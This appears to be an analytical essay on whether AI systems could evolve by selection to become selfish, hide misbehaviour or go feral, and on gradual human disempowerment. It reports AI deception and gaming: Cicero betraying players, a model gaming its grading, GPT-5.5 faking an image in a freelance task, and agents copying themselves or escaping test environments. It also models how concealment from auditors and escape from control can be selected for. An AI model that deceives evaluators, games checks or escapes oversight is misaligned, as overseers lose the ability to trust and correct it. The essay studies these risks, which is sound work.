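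Hiding can also spread without any agent learning to do it. Suppose that out of 1,000 agents, 500 are strict and 499 are openly lax, and auditors catch 10% of the openly lax copies each round. The remaining agent is also lax, but a quirk makes it harder to detect, so auditors catch only 5% of its copies each round. Leaving chance aside, the audits seem to work for about 88 rounds, as the lax share of the population falls from a half to a third, but then that share begins to rise. By about round 146, that one agent's descendants are the majority.

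Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would conceal selfish aims only if it already had them, so deception cannot explain where selfishness came from. But a lax agent in the example needs no aims at all, because being hard to catch for any reason lets it leave more copies. Boudry and Friederich argue more convincingly that a Darwinian build-up of deception would take many generations, during which designers would have to fail to respond effectively. The auditors in the example use the same methods for 146 rounds, or nearly three years if a round takes a week, whereas real auditors might improve theirs.

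Harris reaches a similar conclusion in more general terms. If an AI gains fitness from deceiving human evaluators as well as from real ability, selection favours both. Harris suggests allocating computing power according to performance on well-defined tasks, so that there is no human evaluator to deceive. This would prevent one kind of deception, but objective rules can still reward the wrong thing. Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged agents for each token, even though that rule was objective.

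Hendrycks argues that selecting against bad behaviour can instead produce AIs that hide it. He gives the example of human societies, which have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating either, partly because many people behave well only when others are watching.

Among AIs, he points to Cicero, a system that Meta trained to play the strategy game *Diplomacy*. It would cooperate with a human player, then change its plan and betray them. Cicero shows that training can produce deceptive behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that AIs are evolving to be selfish, because winning at *Diplomacy* takes skill at deception and breaking a promise to win a game is not an attempt to spread.

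Google's result is much weaker evidence that AIs are evolving to be selfish. The penalty changed the behaviour of a single model, without any competition between populations of AIs, and taking a shortcut is not an attempt to spread. Google also noticed the problem and cites it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning, as Boudry and Friederich would expect of a competent breeder. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in separate tests designed to tempt it, although it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

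### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point. If AIs copied themselves without human supervision, with some source of variation, and competed for resources such as computing time and money, blind selection could produce the drives that Hendrycks fears. Such AIs would have gone feral, like escaped farm animals.

They add that highly intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution and so avoid blind selection. But AIs could plan for their own benefit at people's expense. If they competed with one another, that would also limit their choices, much as Hendrycks says competition limits companies.

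In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher argued that AIs capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, is a contained example of an ecosystem. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved, followed by others that exploited the parasites, although none was remotely intelligent.

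Müller and colleagues also think that breeding itself could fail with AI. Breeders of animals and plants have selected for traits such as milk or sugar content, which do not affect people's ability to control the organism. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control other species because they have more of it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

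Boudry restated his position in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette in May 2026. A fuller version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is on his blog. He argues that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about general agents, since a chess program can only play chess. He also cites the writer Will Rinehart's argument that competition is pushing companies towards better alignment, with newer models scoring higher on alignment tests. Higher scores alone don't show whether the models behave better or are better at concealing bad behaviour.

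Boudry's reading of the Darwin Gödel Machine is more persuasive. The system consists of coding agents that modify themselves, and Müller and colleagues present it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests whose scores largely determine which agents reproduce. He also denies that selection becomes blind when many users adapt open models for their own purposes, since thousands of medieval farmers were still crop breeders even though they had no central plan.

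Even so, Boudry now finds it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral, through accident or malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AIs hunting down the feral ones, and points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a competitor, unlike most parasites, can survive without the species it harms. In a footnote, Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He replies that feral AIs would face benign AIs as well as people, but this would protect people only if the benign AIs stayed loyal and kept pace with the feral ones.

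In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that people can judge complex AIs only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged dogs by their outward behaviour. He also argues that a deployed language model would gain nothing by deceiving anyone, because deception would not affect its future spread. Before release, however, developers rely partly on test results to choose which models to deploy and build on, so concealment that improves those results could help a model spread.

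Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in their host computers to do so. They accept that this behavior is not yet the result of evolution, but say it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. AI companies have also reported cases in which agents escaped their test environments. An escaped agent counts as feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense only if it then reproduces without supervision, and its descendants can evolve only if they differ from one another.

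Boudry supports the ban that Müller and colleagues propose on releasing self-replicating agents, but he rejects their appeal to the precautionary principle because delaying a technology can also cause deaths. They disagree mainly about how close the danger is, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without measurable thresholds. They propose testing what a model can do and also assessing the whole system around it for its capacity to evolve.

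## Whether people and AIs compete for the same things, and whether competition can be restrained

AIs can outcompete people only if both need some of the same things, whether people breed the AIs or the AIs go feral. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, residents survive beside stronger newcomers if the overlap in their needs, b, is low enough. If the newcomers help the residents, b is negative, and the residents become more numerous than they would be alone. Today's AIs may be closer to that case, since people build the chips and power stations that AIs run on, and mostly pay for them because AIs are useful.

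### Energy, land and paid work

People and machines have quite different needs. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future*, an opinion article from 2023, points out that machines can do without oxygen and organic food. Bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved, because new ways of living did not replace all the old ones. Similarly, machines could perhaps mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to people.

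Machines don't eat food, but they use land and energy that people need to grow it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AIs might outcompete people for both resources, even while the economy grows. Suppose a field earns its owner $1,000 a year under wheat and $3,000 under solar panels for a data centre. The owner will probably choose the panels, and if enough owners do the same, bread will become more expensive. The effect is small as long as data centres and their power supply occupy little land.

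In such a market, people are safe if they can afford to bid. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at about 60%, roughly where it has been for over a century, and consumer spending at about 70% of output. Most people live on what they earn from work, so competition for paid work probably matters more to them than competition for any one material.

### Comparative advantage and its limit

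According to the old economic principle of comparative advantage, people could still find work alongside machines that were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can check 100 invoices or design 10 circuits, while a person can check 20 invoices or design 1 circuit. If five people each spend an hour checking invoices instead of designing circuits, they free the AI from an hour of checking. The AI then designs 10 more circuits and the people design 5 fewer, so together they design 5 more circuits and check as many invoices as before. People have a comparative advantage in checking invoices because they give up a twentieth of a circuit for each invoice, while the AI gives up a tenth.

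This gain depends on the AI's time being scarce. Suppose anyone can run unlimited copies of the AI at $5 an hour each. An AI then does a person's hour of invoice checking for $1, so the human wage for that work cannot stay above $1 an hour, whatever food and housing cost. Someone who needs $40 a day to live would have to work 40 hours a day. Comparative advantage means both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on.

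The limit applies only to work that AIs can do and that buyers don't mind AIs doing. It rises if chips or electricity run short, because AI time then costs more. Cheap labour should also make many things cheaper, including food and houses if machines learn to farm and build. Land is the main exception, so a lot depends on how much of the cost of living is rent.

Wages might be a poor early warning of trouble. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible scenario, inspired by simulations from the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

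### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid computer work AIs can already do. Hendrycks is one of the senior authors. The index uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers' past work, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, the necessary files, and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633. An AI receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

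In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Part of the rise probably came from giving the newer agents over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Real users could do the same, so the rise is no less relevant to human workers. A successor, Claude Fable 5.2, is better at coding, reasoning and vision, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

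An AI that can do a job may still cost more than a person. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. At a success rate of 15.8%, a client who paid the maximum for every attempt would spend about $950 per acceptable result, more than the average professional charged. At a success rate of 40%, the figure would be $375, which is below the average human price but above the median. Many attempts would cost less than the maximum, but the client would also have to check the results. Checking still takes people, because an automated judge accepted 17.9% of the work of another model, GPT-5.5, when human judges accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model.

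The index leaves out much of the economy. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, back-end programming, and work whose results take time to appear. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork, and they are self-contained, whereas employees often have to find out what needs doing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The index does not measure wages or whether displaced freelancers find other work. It is good evidence that the overlap in computer work is growing fast, but it provides no evidence about the physical work that provides food and shelter.

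### Displacement by obedient AIs

Even if AIs and people needed all the same things, people would not necessarily be harmed if the AIs worked for them, which is why Hendrycks's argument depends on AIs being selfish. Others argue that people could be displaced even if every AI did exactly what it was told, because the institutions that use AIs are also under competitive pressure.

The Scientific American article describes two hypothetical countries run by AIs, in which people no longer do significant economic work. One country devotes itself to satisfying its people's every need. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it becomes more powerful. It might take over the first country and eventually dispense with its own people too.

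The argument is weaker than it looks if the countries leave each other alone. Suppose each starts with an output of 100 and earns 10% a year on whatever it reinvests. The generous country spends half its output on its people and grows at 5% a year, while the frugal one spends a tenth and grows at 9%. The frugal country's people receive less at first, but they overtake the generous country's people after about 43 years. After 50 years they receive about 744 a year, against 573 in the generous country, and their economy is about six and a half times as large.

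The frugal country's people end up destitute only if their share keeps falling. The generous country's people lose out if a stronger neighbour conquers them or outbids them for something they need. A small, generous country with good defences could survive indefinitely. The argument is therefore strongest where countries can conquer one another or depend on the same limited supplies.

The article adds that even if AIs had no desire to dominate, the people using them might, for instance in a company with human owners and machine workers. But then a few people would gain at the expense of the rest, which is different from AIs displacing humanity as a whole.

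Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might stop providing for people. People influence governments and companies by voting and by choosing what to buy. They are also protected, less visibly, because these institutions cannot function without them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Once AIs can fill these roles better or more cheaply, institutions that keep using people fall behind those that switch to AIs. People as a whole could then lose influence even if each AI follows its instructions.

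In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs. As a precedent, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and can therefore be less answerable to their citizens. The precedent is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues. Institutions that people build early enough may therefore outlast the conditions that produced them.

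One reply is that people will own the AIs and can live on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Losing power does not mean losing a living, though, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment. The bigger problem is that many people own very little, and property is secure only while somebody enforces the owner's rights.

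Voters could deal with the first difficulty by taxing AI profits and sharing out the proceeds. Many states already pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution relies on the state, and people who live on its payments have less influence over it than people whose taxes it needs. They also expect AI police and soldiers to make revolt harder, since human ones can refuse orders. Pensions are only a partial counterexample to their argument, because today's workers pay for them and expect to receive them later.

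The law could require human decisions in important matters, or stop AIs from owning property. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but regard them mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. Rules can still be useful despite these problems, but countries have good reason to agree on them jointly.

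*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment would deprive companies of customers and give voters a reason to intervene, and either could slow AI down. Ownership, law and voting would also probably keep working for some time after employers stopped needing people. Nobody knows how long, because no society has yet had a population whose work was almost entirely unnecessary.

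### The price of restraint

Hendrycks's remedies depend on reducing the pressure to compete, and how hard that is depends on how much a developer loses by showing restraint. Suppose a company removes material on cyberattacks from a model's training. Its previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and the new one scores 80% instead of a possible 90%, so the company has given up a sixth of the possible improvement.

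Giving up a model's hacking skill would probably cost a company little money, because most customers do not buy a model for hacking. But if the company lets people download the model, anyone can train it further and perhaps restore the skill.

A company gives up more by delaying a whole model, and may achieve little if it does so alone. Suppose the leading developer is one week ahead of its closest rival and pauses for six weeks. If the rival carries on, dangerous capabilities arrive only one week later. The delay would last the full six weeks only if the leader were at least six weeks ahead or its rivals paused too.

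The pause could still be worthwhile if the leader used the time to make its own model safer. But the leader would end up five weeks behind its rival, and customers might not wait. That makes a long pause much harder to sustain alone than a concession on hacking skills.

### Cowen's challenge and the models that followed

A formal model can show how strong the incentives for good behaviour would have to be. Cowen challenged Hendrycks to produce one in a 2023 Marginal Revolution post. One assumption he wanted it to include was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. He doubted that many people want ruthless assistants.

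The other was that people can use principal-agent contracts, which set an agent's pay so that it does best by doing what its employer wants. Cowen suggested that such contracts might work perfectly if AIs were indifferent to risk. If AIs disliked risk, they would shirk somewhat, but people might stop investing in any that shirked completely.

*Serious Games* (2025) proposes modelling competition between people and AIs as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose something by waiting until one gives up. They might settle on a convention for sharing the prize, depending on how much loss each can bear and how highly each values the prize. The model fits a contest over a single resource better than it fits Cowen's case, in which people choose the AIs and pay for them.

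The model by Lo and Zhao, in which people restore helpful AIs after shared failures, comes closest to what Cowen asked for. It includes a version of his first assumption, but not his contracts. Let p be the chance of a failure in each AI generation, and c the share of its resources that an AI gives up by helping people. People restore a helpful AI with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. Finally, h is the AIs' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of people's ability to restore them. If people offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is:

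f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. Suppose failures occur in 5% of generations and the loss from helping is 10%. If people judge perfectly and AIs cannot restore themselves, f is 0.05/0.10, or 50%. If people judge correctly 90% of the time and AIs can restore themselves a fifth as well as people can, f falls to about 14%.

The answer can change completely if people also reward helpful AIs in normal times. Suppose they give each AI they judge helpful extra resources worth a fraction B of an AI's normal earnings. Selection then favours completely helpful AIs once (2s − 1)B is at least c. With 90% accuracy (s = 0.9) and a cost of 10% (c = 0.1), a reward of 12.5% is enough. This supports Cowen's view that customers' preferences belong in the basic model. But people must be able to keep providing these rewards, and Kulveit and colleagues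 expect them to lose the means to do so.

In one set of Lo and Zhao's simulations, AIs could partly restore themselves, and people's ability to restore AIs depended on the size of the human population. As the human population grew, AIs became more helpful, which helped the population grow further. Decline reinforced itself in the same way. In 52% of 1,000 runs that differed only in when failures occurred, AIs became helpful enough within ten human generations to secure lasting human growth. Lo and Zhao present such results as theoretical because the model's quantities are hard to estimate.

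They also find that harsher penalties can backfire. In their example, helping people reduces an AI's copies by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Inspectors misjudge one AI in ten. If the penalty removes less than about 12% of a penalized AI's copies, the AIs that ignore people spread fastest. If it removes more than about 56%, the fakers do, because helpful AIs lose too many copies to mistaken penalties. Better inspection widens the range of penalties that let helpful AIs spread fastest. If inspectors misjudged only one AI in twenty, no penalty in this example would be too harsh.

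Control also has to last. If people lifted the penalties and stopped distinguishing between helpful and unhelpful AIs when restoring them after failures, helpful AIs would lose ground. If helping reduces an AI's spread by 5% per generation and failures are rare, the ratio of completely helpful to completely unhelpful AIs falls by a factor of about 13 over 50 AI generations, which is one human generation at about two AI generations a year. A temporary pause or law would therefore have little lasting effect on which AIs spread, unless people used the time to set up rewards that continued afterwards.
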